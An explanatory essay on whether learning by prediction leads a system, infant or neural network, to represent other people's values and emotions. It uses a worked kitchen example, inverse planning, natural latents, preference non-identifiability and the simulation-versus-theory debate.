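# Does learning by prediction produce the concept that other people have values and emotions?

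## What the question asks, and what would count as an answer

People explain what others do by what those others want, believe and feel. Psychologists call this capacity theory of mind, and they disagree about where it comes from. One account is that a capable enough system will develop it just by learning to predict its observations, without anyone building it in or teaching it. The system would come to represent other people as having values and emotions of their own because that is the simplest way to predict them. The idea applies to both infants and artificial neural networks, and researchers have looked for evidence in both.

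Suppose a learner watches a kitchen through a fixed camera, and its only task is to predict what happens next. Anna comes in, opens one cupboard after another, lifts the lid off the coffee tin and finds it empty. She sighs, puts on her coat and leaves for the shop.

Much of this needs no idea of Anna's mind. People who open a cupboard and take nothing out tend to open the next one, and people who put on coats tend to go outside. Such rules fail when something unusual happens. If a neighbour meets Anna at the door and hands her a jar of coffee, a learner that relies on the usual sequence of coat, door and street predicts that she walks on, while a learner that represents her goal of getting coffee predicts that she turns back.

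But the goal ends once she has her coffee. To predict what she will order next week in a hotel that serves both tea and coffee, the learner needs to represent a lasting preference and attribute it to Anna in particular, since her brother in the same kitchen would have made tea and stayed in. The sigh is evidence of an emotion as well. If Anna is frustrated, she may be curt with the flatmate who finished the tin and shut the door harder than usual, which the learner couldn't predict just from her liking coffee.

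### The terms

The learner in the kitchen is self-supervised, which means it learns to predict parts of the data from other parts, without labels or rewards. Nobody tells it that Anna is frustrated, for example. It takes in the video up to some moment and assigns probabilities to what might follow. Training then adjusts the learner so that it would have given the actual continuation more probability. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all moments t, where xₜ is the observation at moment t. Language models start out the same way, with pieces of text in place of video frames.

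To predict well, a learner can form a world model, an internal model of what causes its observations. The University of Basel's *Blueprints of the Mind* describes such a model as a set of possible states of the world, together with the likelihood that each state would produce the evidence at hand. Some of these states never appear on camera. "The tin is empty" is a latent variable until Anna lifts the lid: the learner does not observe it, but infers it because it helps to explain what it does observe. "Anna wants coffee" is a latent variable too, except that no lid ever comes off. If z stands for what Anna might want, the forecast is

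P(next | past) = Σ P(next | z, past) · P(z | past), summed over every z.

The learner makes one forecast for each thing a person might want, then averages the forecasts, giving more weight to the wants that the person's past behaviour better supports.

An abstraction is a summary that drops most of the detail and keeps what matters for prediction. The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* gives the example of an apple, whose exact physical description has about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, although a few numbers such as position and momentum often suffice. "Wants coffee" would similarly summarise a person's actions in opening cupboards, putting on a coat and going to the shop.

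*Folk Psychology as a Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997, revised 2025) gives three minimal requirements for theory of mind on the standard reading. The observer must attribute attitudes such as belief and desire, give those attitudes a content, and understand how they fit together. For example, Anna reaches for a tin because she wants coffee and believes that the tin holds some, and explaining her action takes both the desire and the belief. Despite the name, nobody needs to hold a literal theory. Malle, in *Theory of Mind*, prefers to call it a toolbox of many separate processes.

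A value is something an agent wants or cares about. It guides the agent's choices across situations and may differ from what the learner wants. An emotion concept is a representation of a state such as fear that links the state's causes, its expressions and the behaviour that follows. A self-model is the part of a world model that represents the learner's own body, states and behaviour. The Basel text illustrates how a self-model might start. A player presses the up arrow and two figures on the screen move up, then presses the right arrow and only one of them moves right, so the player now knows which figure it is controlling.

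### Three claims

The emergence claim is that prediction alone leads a capable learner to represent others' values and emotions. The convergence claim is that learners with different designs and data arrive at the same concept. The reuse claim is that the learner represents others' states with concepts it already uses for its own. Each claim can be true while the other two are false, but a person can easily hold all three. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Beren Millidge expects any self-supervised world model with enough capacity and data to develop theory of mind. Millidge also expects such a model to store "me" and "others" together, because keeping every concept twice is wasteful.

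Emergence could happen without the others. The camera in the kitchen has no body and no goals, so the network behind it has almost no self-model to borrow from, but it could still learn that Anna wants coffee. A second network with a different design might also learn this but represent it differently, for example by merging what Anna wants and what she expects into one quantity for how strongly a place attracts her. Both networks would then represent something of her values without sharing a concept.

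Convergence can occur without emergence. Suppose ten networks learn from footage in which human annotators have labelled every scene "frustrated", "relieved" or "content". All ten may learn the same emotion concept, but they got it from the annotators. If they learn no such concept from unlabelled footage, the emergence claim is false. The networks also have no self-model, so the reuse claim is false too.

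Reuse can occur without the others. A household robot could have an internal signal for its own low battery that its designers have wired to stand for Anna's need for coffee as well. The robot would then represent her state with a concept it uses for itself, but prediction would have played no part in producing that concept. A robot with a different body and different needs, wired on the same principle, would have a different concept of Anna. If learners understand others through themselves, then learners with very different selves should understand others differently, so reuse can even work against convergence.

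The emergence claim is that learning by prediction alone is enough to produce the concept. A four-year-old who understands Anna may have worked it out from evidence or may have inherited it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes nativists, who hold that normally developing children are born with the core mental concepts, and opponents who think that children construct and revise a theory of mind much as scientists do. Others compare it to literacy, which people learn from their culture. A child's success therefore supports the emergence claim only to the extent that the rival explanations can be ruled out. Engineers know what they built into an artificial network, so the difficulty there is what the network was trained on. Human-written text is full of words for feelings, which come close to being labels, and developers usually train language models further on human ratings.

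None of the three claims implies that the learner cares about Anna. A shopkeeper who knows how badly she wants coffee can use that knowledge to charge her more. Millidge expects AIXI, an idealised, purely theoretical agent that plans to maximise its own reward, to have a very sophisticated theory of mind but no empathy. Whether a shared concept makes a learner more likely to care is disputed, but *Against empathy-by-default*, a reply to Millidge, grants that a person's thoughts about their own happiness and a friend's happiness overlap in meaning, and that this overlap lasts with or without sympathy.

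### Grades of the concept

The claim that a learner "represents Anna's values and emotions" can be weak or strong. Butterfill's *Tracking and Representing Others' Mental States* compares this to physics. Two people may both represent the weight of a stone, one with a Newtonian model of the physical world and the other with an Aristotelian one, and they will make different mistakes. Likewise, a learner's model of minds may be rough or rich, and it is useful to distinguish five grades.

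The lowest level is a regularity in behaviour. Butterfill distinguishes tracking a mental state from representing it. A learner tracks whether Anna has seen the tin if some process in the learner depends, and not by accident, on whether she has seen it. Within limits, the learner can do this by following her line of sight, which takes only geometry. Pure behaviour reading can also divide the stream of movement into units, sort the units into kinds such as reaching or searching, and detect which units tend to follow which, much as listeners group sounds into words.

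Butterfill conjectures that prediction from regularities alone struggles when the connected events lie far apart, with any number of other events between them. For example, Anna notices on Monday that the coffee is running low, and on Thursday she buys some on the way home. This seems a reasonable limit for birds and apes. But a large language model routinely links distant passages of a long text, so the limit is a poor guide to what such a network can do by regularities alone.

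A learner represents a goal when it treats quite different movements as pursuing the same thing. Malle describes this as seeing the systematic relation between an agent and the object it pursues, across various circumstances. For example, opening a cupboard, walking to the shop and borrowing from a neighbour's jar look different, but a learner that represents the goal can group them as ways to get coffee.

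A preference lasts longer than a single errand, and the best test of whether a learner understands preferences is one that differs from the learner's own. An observer who likes tea and assumes that everyone else does too will predict well among tea drinkers. Malle calls this projection, and regards it as an absence of perspective taking, because the observer has equated the other person's view with their own. Projection can be told apart from perspective taking only when the observer meets someone like Anna, whose preference is different. In the interviews that *Theory of mind on demand* (2026) analyses, people mostly justified attributing a preference by pointing to behaviour, for example that a best friend prefers blonde women because all his girlfriends were blonde. They also based one inference on another, as when they inferred a mother's intention to be a good wife partly from what was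 important to her.

The concept of an emotion links causes to actions. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, describe the observer's model as a causal chain in which the outcome of an event, together with the person's beliefs and desires, causes an emotion, and the emotion causes expressions and actions. The observer in the kitchen sees the empty tin, the sigh and the coat, and has to infer the rest. Ong and colleagues counted 47 possible inferences that involve the emotion, and 21 remained after they removed those that reduce to simpler ones. For example, the learner can predict frustration from the empty tin and Anna's wish for coffee. It can infer from the tin and the sigh that she wanted coffee and expected to find some. It can also infer that she would not have sighed if the tin had been full. A learner that has only paired the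 sound of a sigh with the word "frustrated" cannot make any of these inferences.

Judging by people, the concept of emotion depends on the concept of preference. In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) used a British game show in which two players secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. Observers predicted how strongly players would feel each of 20 emotions. The researchers' model inferred what a player valued and expected from that player's single choice, compared the outcome with both, and then predicted the player's emotions. When the model assumed that players cared only about money, it could not account for the observers' predictions. It also had to include concern for fairness and reputation, and these social preferences contributed to its predictions of nearly every emotion.

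Houlihan and colleagues were studying observers' concept of emotion, so they compared their model with the observers and did not check what the players felt. That omission points to the highest grade, felt experience, which is the idea that there is something it is like for Anna to be frustrated. Adding this idea would hardly improve a forecast of what she does, because her frustration has the same causes and effects either way. A learner might correctly predict what Anna will say about how it feels without having the idea. The philosopher David Lewis thought that common sense characterises mental states by their causal roles. Someone who agrees with him will find that the emotion concept leaves little out, while someone who disagrees will find that it leaves out the main thing. The evidence bears on regularities, goals, preferences and emotions, but it does not settle whether any learner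 represents felt experience, let alone has it.

### Five tests

Correct predictions about Anna do not show how the learner arrived at them. Butterfill discusses an imaginary demon that is blind to minds but has perfect knowledge of past behaviour and unlimited capacity to sort it. The demon would predict Anna's behaviour at least as well as any mind reader. The debate over chimpanzees stalled over a similar problem. *Snipping or Editing?* recounts that one side argues that a single attributed mental state unifies many behaviours that would otherwise each need a rule. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk reply that the attribution needs behavioural rules as well, so one might as well leave out this middle step. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* treats Andrew Whiten's proposal to look for an "intervening variable", the middle step itself, as the nearest thing to a criterion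 that both sides could accept. Such a variable is hard to look for in a raven, but researchers can search for it inside an artificial network.

| Test | What it would look like for Anna | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| The representation is present | A probe, which is a simple classifier that researchers train on the network's internal activity, reads off whether she wants coffee or tea | Emergence |
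| It generalises to new situations | The same probe still works in a hotel, or with a person who is new to the network | Emergence, and the grade of the concept |
| It affects predictions | Researchers shift the internal activity from "coffee" towards "tea", a method called steering, and the network now predicts that she fills the kettle and stays in | Emergence |
| It recurs in other learners | Networks with other designs and other data contain a matching representation | Convergence |
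| It is shared with the self-model | The same representation serves when the learner predicts its own behaviour, and a change to it alters both forecasts | Reuse |

A successful probe is weak evidence by itself. It may detect only the sound of the sigh, in which case it will also indicate frustration when Anna sighs with pleasure over her first sip. The probe therefore has to be tested in new situations, especially ones that keep the cue but change its cause. The information may also be present in the network without affecting its output, and steering checks whether it has an effect. If training also used labels or rewards, passing all of these tests would not show that prediction alone would have been enough.

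Recurrence can mislead too, since learners can agree just because they learned from the same source. *An ontology of representations* argues that current AI systems converge on the human-scale world "as filtered through human instruments and theories", rather than on reality's own divisions. The agreement can also be shallow. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* cites image classifiers that recognise an apple as people do, until someone makes a change to the picture that people barely notice and the classifier labels it "toaster". Agreement is stronger evidence when the learners have different senses and data, and when it persists on unusual inputs.

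To support the reuse claim, a new experience of the learner's own must change its predictions about others. Overlap is not enough, because a concept of frustration that was neutral between persons from the start would apply equally well to Anna and the learner without any reuse. Comparative psychologists can look for such a change with the goggles test, which Cecilia Heyes proposed. An animal wears a pair of unfamiliar goggles, learns whether it can see through them, and then has to judge what someone else can see in the same goggles. *Great apes use self experience to anticipate* (Kano and colleagues, 2019) reports that apes draw on their own experience in this way, while *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others’ visual access* (2024) reports that dogs do not in a similar test. Both studies concern seeing, which is simpler than wanting or being frustrated.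 The design also presupposes a learner that has experiences of its own. The kitchen camera has practically none, and it is not obvious what would count as such an experience for a language model.

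## Why a predictor would represent other people's values and emotions

People cause much of the change in most data a learner is likely to see. In a film of a kitchen, the furniture stays still and is easy to predict, so much of the remaining error comes from predicting what the person there will do. That depends on the person's wants, beliefs and moods, which the camera cannot record. An estimate of these, such as that the person likes coffee, also helps predict what they will do in other rooms and with other objects. It therefore lowers the learner's errors, and training strengthens whatever internal activity represents it.

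In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, an essay labelled "pretty speculative", Beren Millidge briefly argues that modelling other agents as agents is a natural abstraction, meaning a summary that the structure of the world favours, and that it has "an extremely high payoff in terms of predictive loss". Millidge expects a learner that treats people as objects without agency, or as fixed stimulus-response mappings with no internal state, to miss many important predictions. Millidge finds this intuitively obvious and does not measure the reduction in loss.

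Representing Anna's wants helps a learner predict because it gives the learner a short description that carries over from old cases to new ones. The learner infers her wants from past observations, so the estimate adds no information about the future beyond what they contain. With unlimited memory and unlimited examples of every possible past, the learner could look up the right forecast in a table, like Butterfill's imaginary demon. Real learners need the short description because they have limited memory and almost never meet exactly the same past twice. In simple cases, one can count how much shorter the description is than the table.

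### What a ranking saves

Suppose Anna chooses between every pair of 10 foods. There are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so a learner that treats her choices as unrelated needs 45 bits to record them, one per choice. If she chooses by a strict ranking, the learner only has to record which of the 10! = 3,628,800 possible rankings is hers, which takes log₂(10!) ≈ 21.8 bits. Only about one in 9.7 million possible patterns of choices fits a ranking, so if Anna's choices fit one, it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

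With 100 foods, the list takes 4,950 bits and the ranking about 525. The gap widens as foods are added, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of foods, while the length of the ranking grows only a little faster than the number of foods. The learner also has to store the rule that a person picks whichever food they rank higher, but it needs to store this only once and can reuse it for Anna's brother and everyone else.

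The ranking also predicts choices that the learner has never seen. If Anna picks soup over salad and salad over toast, she should pick soup over toast. With ten foods, the nine choices between neighbours in the ranking are enough to predict her choice for all 45 pairs, while a list of her past choices can't predict her choice for a pair until the learner has seen that pair.

Real choices are noisier than this. Suppose Anna goes against her ranking at random in 10% of her choices. The learner must then record the exceptions too, which takes about 0.47 bits per choice, or 21.1 bits for 45 choices. The total is 42.9 bits, only slightly shorter than the list, and if she goes against the ranking more than about 11.5% of the time, the list is shorter. With 100 foods and the same 10% of exceptions, the ranking and its exceptions take about 2,850 bits, compared with 4,950 for the list, and the list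 becomes shorter only if she goes against the ranking in more than roughly 31% of her choices. Noise can therefore wipe out the saving when the learner has seen few of Anna's choices, but much of the saving can remain once it has seen many.

Inconsistent choices can also follow a pattern. If Anna has one ranking in winter and another in summer, the learner can store both in 43.6 bits and predict 90 choices. If she wavers mainly between foods she likes about equally, it helps to store how much she likes each food as well as the order. But if her choices follow no pattern, a ranking doesn't help predict them, so reducing prediction error would not lead the learner to keep one.

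### What an emotion adds

Anna's preferences are the same on the day she finds the tin empty as on the day before, but her frustration changes how she behaves. *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind* (2022) treats such changes as evidence of emotion. An emotion may make a person act differently from what their beliefs and goals alone would predict, so the observer compares the predicted action with the actual one and infers the emotion from the difference. This takes at least two time steps, because an emotion that arises in one step affects the person's actions in the next.

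Once the observer has inferred a person's emotion, it can use that emotion to predict the person's behavior and expression. In an example from *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020), which builds on the causal chain of Ong and colleagues, anger makes a person more likely to scold others, and scolding is evidence of anger.

Like the ranking, a variable for an emotion reduces the number of connections a predictor has to learn. Suppose six kinds of event frustrate people, such as finding a tin empty or missing a bus, and frustration has five observable effects. Without a variable for frustration, the predictor has to learn 30 separate connections between events and effects. The variable reduces that to 11, with six connections from the events to the variable and five from the variable to the effects. When the predictor learns that a frozen laptop also frustrates people, it can predict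 all five effects by adding one connection.

Predicting through an emotion works only to the extent that the event causes its effects through that emotion. People who miss a bus look up the next one, while people who find an empty tin do not, even if their frustration is similar. To predict such differences, the learner must link each event directly to the behavior that follows. An emotion concept is useful because very different events share some consequences.

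### Recovering a goal from actions

The best-known formal model of how an observer infers what someone wants comes from Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. Planning starts with a goal and arrives at actions. The observer runs the calculation backwards, from the actions to the goal. The model assumes that people usually choose the action that serves their goal best, but not always:

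P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The value of an action is the negative of the cost that the person should expect on the way to the goal. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a high β they almost always choose the best action. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

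Suppose Anna leaves her building for either the café or the post office. Based on her past errands, the learner gives the café a probability of 20%. A left turn at the first crossing puts her three blocks from the café, and a right turn puts her five blocks from it. For the post office, the distances are reversed. If each block subtracts 1 from a route's value and β is 1, she turns left with a probability of e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵) = 0.88 if she wants the café, and 0.12 if she wants the post office. After she turns left, the café has a weight of 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.176 and the post office 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.096, so the probability of the café rises to 65%.

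Tracking her goal improves the next forecast. Suppose the second crossing offers the same two-block advantage. A learner that does not connect the two crossings still gives a left turn a probability of 27%, while one that tracks her goal gives it 0.65 × 0.88 + 0.35 × 0.12, or 61%. If she does turn left, the first learner's error is 1.88 bits and the second's is 0.71. The second learner then raises its probability that she is going to the café from 65% to 93%.

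Baker and colleagues compared such models with people. Their participants watched animated dots move through simple mazes, were told that the dots were intelligent aliens, and rated which of three marked places each alien was heading for. In the first experiment, with 16 participants, the best model's predictions correlated 0.97 with the average ratings. That model assumed that goals usually persist but occasionally change. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, extended the method to social goals, such as helping someone up a hill or getting in their way. *AutoToM* (2025) generalizes the method to any set of mental variables and can also predict the next observation. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) still uses the approach.

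All of these models have a lot of knowledge built in. Baker and colleagues gave theirs the effort the agent's actions take, the workings of the maze and the assumption that the dots pursue goals. Their results support the idea that a planner plus a goal variable describes well how people infer goals. They don't show whether a learner without this built-in knowledge would discover the planner just by learning to predict.

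### When a shortcut is enough

Baker and colleagues also tested a simpler rule, that the agent is probably heading for whatever it last moved towards. In the first experiment, the rule's predictions correlated 0.96 with people's ratings, almost as high as the best model's. It went wrong mainly when the last step was ambiguous but the earlier path was not. For example, an agent that had walked around a wall instead of through a gap in it was probably not heading for the place straight behind the gap.

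The difference was much larger in the third experiment, where 23 participants saw an agent's earlier journeys and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. A model that could represent a fixed stop on the way to the final goal correlated 0.96 with their judgements. The shortcut, which the researchers had to extend before it could make such predictions, correlated 0.54, as did the inverse-planning model that had done best in the first experiment. The simplest inverse-planning model, which had a single fixed goal, correlated −0.03. A goal variable was therefore not enough without the right assumptions about what kinds of goals agents have.

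A predictor may therefore learn only the shortcut if the shortcut rarely fails on its data. Suppose it fails in one situation out of 100, and each failure takes five extra bits to encode. A goal variable then saves 0.05 bits per situation on average. If describing the variable and the planner takes 1,000 bits, the predictor needs 20,000 situations to save that many. A small learner trained on footage of people walking straight to visible objects may never reach that point, while a large learner with varied data should.

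People also seem to take shortcuts. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018), full inverse planning matched people's inferences less well on more complex tasks, with a correlation of −0.71 between measured complexity and match quality. So a learner could predict others as well as people do without carrying out the whole calculation.

### Why learners might settle on the same variable

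If a variable such as Anna's ranking is useful to one learner, we might expect a very different learner to find it too. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem that makes part of this idea precise. They imagine two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who are idealised learners that reason by the rules of probability. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two sets of observations but may explain them with different latent variables. The theorem gives the conditions under which Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his may be.

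Let the two sets of observations be Anna's food choices in March and in April. Alice's variable has to meet two conditions:

- Mediation: once Alice knows the variable, March contains no further information about April. The variable accounts for everything that connects the two months.
- Redundancy: either month is enough by itself to work out the variable.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. One of their examples is the bias of a die rolled 1,000 times. The first 500 rolls and the last 500 give nearly the same estimate of the bias, and once you know the bias, neither half helps to predict the other. Anna's ranking is similar if it is stable and she makes plenty of choices each month.

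In the proof, Bob's variable must also account for everything that connects March and April. Anyone can recover the ranking from either month alone, so the ranking is part of that connection, and Bob's variable must contain it. Conversely, Bob could use the complete record of either month as his variable, since either one trivially satisfies mediation. Alice can therefore be certain of a translation only if her variable is recoverable from each record, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents have natural latents, each can work out the other's.

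The result tolerates small errors. In a worked example, Carol flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that side.

The assumptions are demanding, however. Alice and Bob must already make the same predictions, divide the observations into the same parts, and each have a variable that fully explains the connection between those parts. A natural latent also has to exist, and often none does. For example, if a bad mood at the end of March carries over into April, the ranking doesn't account for everything that connects the two months. If Anna eats nothing but soup in March, nobody can recover her ranking from that month.

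Emotions fit the conditions less well than values. Frustration may cause both a sigh and a slammed door, but the sigh alone could equally mean relief, so redundancy fails. Redundancy might hold approximately over longer stretches, such as ten minutes of Anna's face and ten minutes of her voice. If natural latents explain why learners agree, learners should agree more about lasting preferences than about passing emotions.

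The theorem also isn't enough to establish the convergence claim. If Bob uses the whole record of March, he could work out Anna's ranking from what he has stored, but he may never have done so. Wentworth and Lorell suggest why a learner might. A natural latent is the smallest variable that carries all the information March gives about April, so a system that has to pass this information through a narrow channel should tend to represent it. They offer this as an intuition, not a proof, and researchers would have to measure how similar trained networks are.

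### Where simplicity runs out

Two learners can disagree about what their variables mean even when each can work out the other's variable from its own. Suppose one learner ranks ten foods from Anna's favourite to her least favourite and assumes she picks the food she likes most, while another reverses the ranking and assumes she picks the food she likes least. They predict the same choice for all 45 pairs of foods, both rankings take 21.8 bits, and the two rules are equally long. Neither predictive accuracy nor simplicity can therefore show whether Anna loves soup or hates it and always chooses what she hates.

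Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives the worth of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and even complete knowledge of it is compatible with any reward function, because the planner could ignore the reward and do exactly what the person does.

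Choosing the simplest pair that fits would not reliably select a sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, and find that several absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. In one, the person wants nothing and the planner contains all of their behaviour. In another, the person takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever they in fact do and 0 for everything else. Any sensible pair also has a mirror image, in which the reward function and the planner are both reversed. The mirror image is hardly longer than the original because adding two minus signs takes very little code.

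Inverse planning has the same mirror-image ambiguity, because exp(β × value) stays the same if β and the value both change sign. Baker and colleagues avoid it by assuming that β is positive.

A program's length depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a language in which basic operations such as negation are short, which seems fair. They also sketch a proof that the problem remains if one counts a program's running time as well as its length. Because human biases are numerous and irregular, they conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, but they do not prove it. The mirror image does not depend on that conjecture, so the food example holds even if the conjecture is false.

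A learner still saves bits by storing a ranking, and Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already predicts the person perfectly. But the result undermines the inference that a learner represents what Anna values because it stores a variable that predicts her choices. Suppose she does her tax return on the last night every year. She may prefer to keep her other evenings free, or she may want to finish early but procrastinate. Both explanations predict the same late night, but a friend would leave her alone if they believed the first and remind her in good time if they believed the second.

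### What could break the tie

Anna's expressions don't rule out the mirror image, in which she hates soup. She smiles at soup and grimaces at salad, which is odd if she hates soup, but the mirror image can also assume that she smiles at things she hates. This adds only one more minus sign. Smiles are also actions, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result already covers them.

However, the reversal becomes less worrying the more complete it is. If Anna seeks out what she "hates", smiles when she gets it, misses it when it is gone and thanks whoever brings it, then anyone who agrees with David Lewis that causal roles characterise mental states will conclude that this "hatred" is liking under another name. A complete reversal would then not be an error. This answer does not help with the tax return, where the two accounts disagree about how much of Anna's behaviour comes from her wants and how much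 from her failings. Her dismay at midnight is evidence that she procrastinates only if the observer already assumes something about what dismay expresses.

Language provides more evidence than other behaviour alone. Anna may say, for example, that she meant to finish weeks ago. Speech is behaviour too, and people misreport themselves, but text is full of judgements about whether people's actions reflect wants, mistakes or weaknesses. A learner that predicts text has to predict how people make these judgements. Because the judgements often agree, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about wants and rationality that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they did not learn from observation. A language model could pick up these assumptions from what people write.

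A predictor that learned from people's judgments about values and emotions would acquire the concept as people use it, including their disagreements. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour differently, and other work in which the order of the questions changed what people reported about their own values. These judgments are also close to labels, as words for feelings are, so learning from them gives weaker support to the claim that the concept emerges from prediction.

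Another option is to inspect the person's reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, a poker player with a very strong hand who calls Bob's bet. She might want money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she might want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confident play that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, but her reasoning differs, so someone who could inspect it might tell which motive she had. They would first have to know what each part of her reasoning stands for, and a learner that only watches the game cannot see her reasoning at all.

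In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that even a perfectly rational person's behaviour, free of biases, leaves their values ambiguous. People care about things they infer rather than observe directly, such as whether their friends are happy and don't just look happy. But their behaviour depends only on their own estimate of how things are. If Anna wants real coffee and her hotel serves a perfect imitation, she drinks it as contentedly as someone who cares only about the taste. An observer also can't learn from her choices how much she values the happiness of people whom those choices will never affect.

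Some things people value may not exist. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. An accurate model of the world has no ghosts in it, so a learner can represent this value only as part of the person's own picture of the world. That is enough for prediction, which rewards the learner for knowing what a person thinks would satisfy them. Knowing what really would satisfy them improves prediction mainly when people find out the difference, as when a guest reads the label on the hotel's coffee and feels cheated. A learner that has seen enough guests read labels could still learn that many of them want more than the taste.

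A learner might settle both kinds of ambiguity by assuming that other people are like itself. A person who picks soup because they like it can assume that Anna also picks what she likes, which determines the direction of her ranking. If they share her picture of the world, they also have a good idea of what she means by coffee. Liu and Spelke (2016) describe the assumption that people seek rewards and avoid costs as a long-standing principle in theories of how people understand one another, but leave its origin open. The assumption could come from a learner's own experience of choosing, as the reuse claim suggests, but the kitchen camera has no such experience.

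## Whether the concept is built from the learner's model of itself

A learner with wants and feelings of its own already has some of the concepts it needs to predict Anna. It knows from its own experience that wanting coffee and finding the tin empty is frustrating, and that frustration makes one curt. It could apply this knowledge to her or learn about her frustration from scratch. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Beren Millidge estimates that keeping every concept twice, once for the learner and once for everyone else, would take at least twice the storage and twice the data. A single concept of frustration would be enough for both if the learner marked whose frustration it was.

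In the earlier example, the six kinds of frustrating event and five effects of frustration need 11 connections. Adding a second copy for the learner itself would bring the total to 22, while a shared concept needs only the original 11 and the marker. With the shared concept, a learner that finds out for itself that a frozen laptop is frustrating can predict how Anna will react to one, without having seen anyone else in that situation.

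For a learner that knows many people, however, most of the saving in storage comes from using one concept for all the other people. Suppose it knows 20 people and each concept of frustration takes 11 connections. Separate concepts for each of them and for itself would take 21 × 11 = 231 connections. One concept for the 20 others and one for itself would take 22, which saves 209. Merging those two concepts would save only 11 more, and a large network has plenty of room for 11 connections.

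A better reason to share a concept between self and others is that the learner has more data about itself. It is present for all of its own frustrations but sees few of Anna's. Someone who has often had toothache but has rarely watched another person have it can predict more by pooling the two kinds of experience.

Pooling helps less where the two kinds of experience differ. For example, the learner feels only its own pain and sees only Anna's grimace. It first has to learn that the pain and the grimace go together, perhaps from a mirror, from burning its hand on the same pan as Anna, or from hearing people use one word for both. Pooling can also lead to projection, as when an observer who likes tea predicts that Anna will order it.

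The duplication argument also doesn't show where the shared concept came from. A learner that worked out what frustration is by watching other people, and only later applied the concept to itself, would avoid just as much duplication.

### Simulation and theory

Philosophers have long debated whether people understand others by using their own minds as a model. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced the modern form of this idea, simulation theory, in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became its best-known defender. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess player who wants to predict her opponent's next move. She imagines being in the opponent's position, decides what to do given the opponent's goals and beliefs, and attributes that decision to the opponent. She doesn't need general knowledge of how people make decisions because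 she uses her own ability to make them.

The main rival is theory theory, which holds that people understand others by applying knowledge, often unconscious, about how beliefs, desires and actions are connected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theory theorists think that people use this knowledge to understand themselves as well as others. Some philosophers combine the two accounts.

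Inverse planning is compatible with either view. To calculate how likely Anna is to turn left if she wants to go to the café, the learner needs a planner. It could run its own planner with her goal, which would be simulation, or use a separate model of how people plan, which would be theory. Both methods give the same forecast as long as the learner plans as other people do. But if the learner tends to abandon errands when it rains, a simulation will predict that Anna turns back in the rain, even if she never does.

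Daniel Dennett objected that simulation is a kind of theorising. The encyclopedia article *Simulation Theory* recounts his example of someone who imagines being a suspension bridge and asks what they will do when the wind blows. The answer depends on how much they know about the physics of bridges, and imagining being another person may depend on psychological knowledge in the same way. Goldman replied by distinguishing theory-driven from process-driven simulation. People need physics to simulate a bridge because nothing in them works like one, but they can simulate another person's decisions by using their own mind, without knowing how it works.

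Simulation theorists also disagree about what makes one mental state a simulation of another. Goldman proposed that the first state must resemble the second and have the function of doing so. Susan Hurley objected that this definition includes cases that aren't simulation. Suppose Lisa sees a yellow banana, and someone with an extraordinary knowledge of vision calculates an accurate mental image of what she sees. The image resembles Lisa's experience, but it came from a theory. Hurley therefore required reuse, meaning that the same mechanism must produce both states. Goldman replied that someone who pictures the Golden Gate Bridge while Lisa looks at her banana reuses the right mechanism, the visual system, but isn't simulating her experience. The encyclopedia's definition requires both resemblance and reuse.

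By that standard, the same parts of an artificial network would have to produce its activity for "I am frustrated" and "Anna is frustrated," and finding that the activity is similar would not be enough.

Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft make an argument from economy like Millidge's, but about mechanisms instead of concepts. Heal imagined a mind with two decision-making mechanisms that follow the same logic, one for real decisions and one for imagined ones. Currie and Ravenscroft think a single mechanism is more likely, partly because it is more economical and partly because imagined decisions draw on a person's real beliefs, which would be hard to explain if the mechanisms were separate.

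Some evidence for reuse comes from vision. Patients with left neglect, who do not notice the left half of what is in front of them, also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people could reuse mental processes in this way without relying on them to understand each other.

Simulation can be automatic or deliberate. In the perception-action model that Stephanie Preston and Frans de Waal proposed in 2002, attending to another's state automatically activates one's own representation of that state, which then prepares the matching bodily response. Goldman calls this kind of automatic mirroring "low-level" simulation and deliberately imagining oneself in another's place "high-level" simulation.

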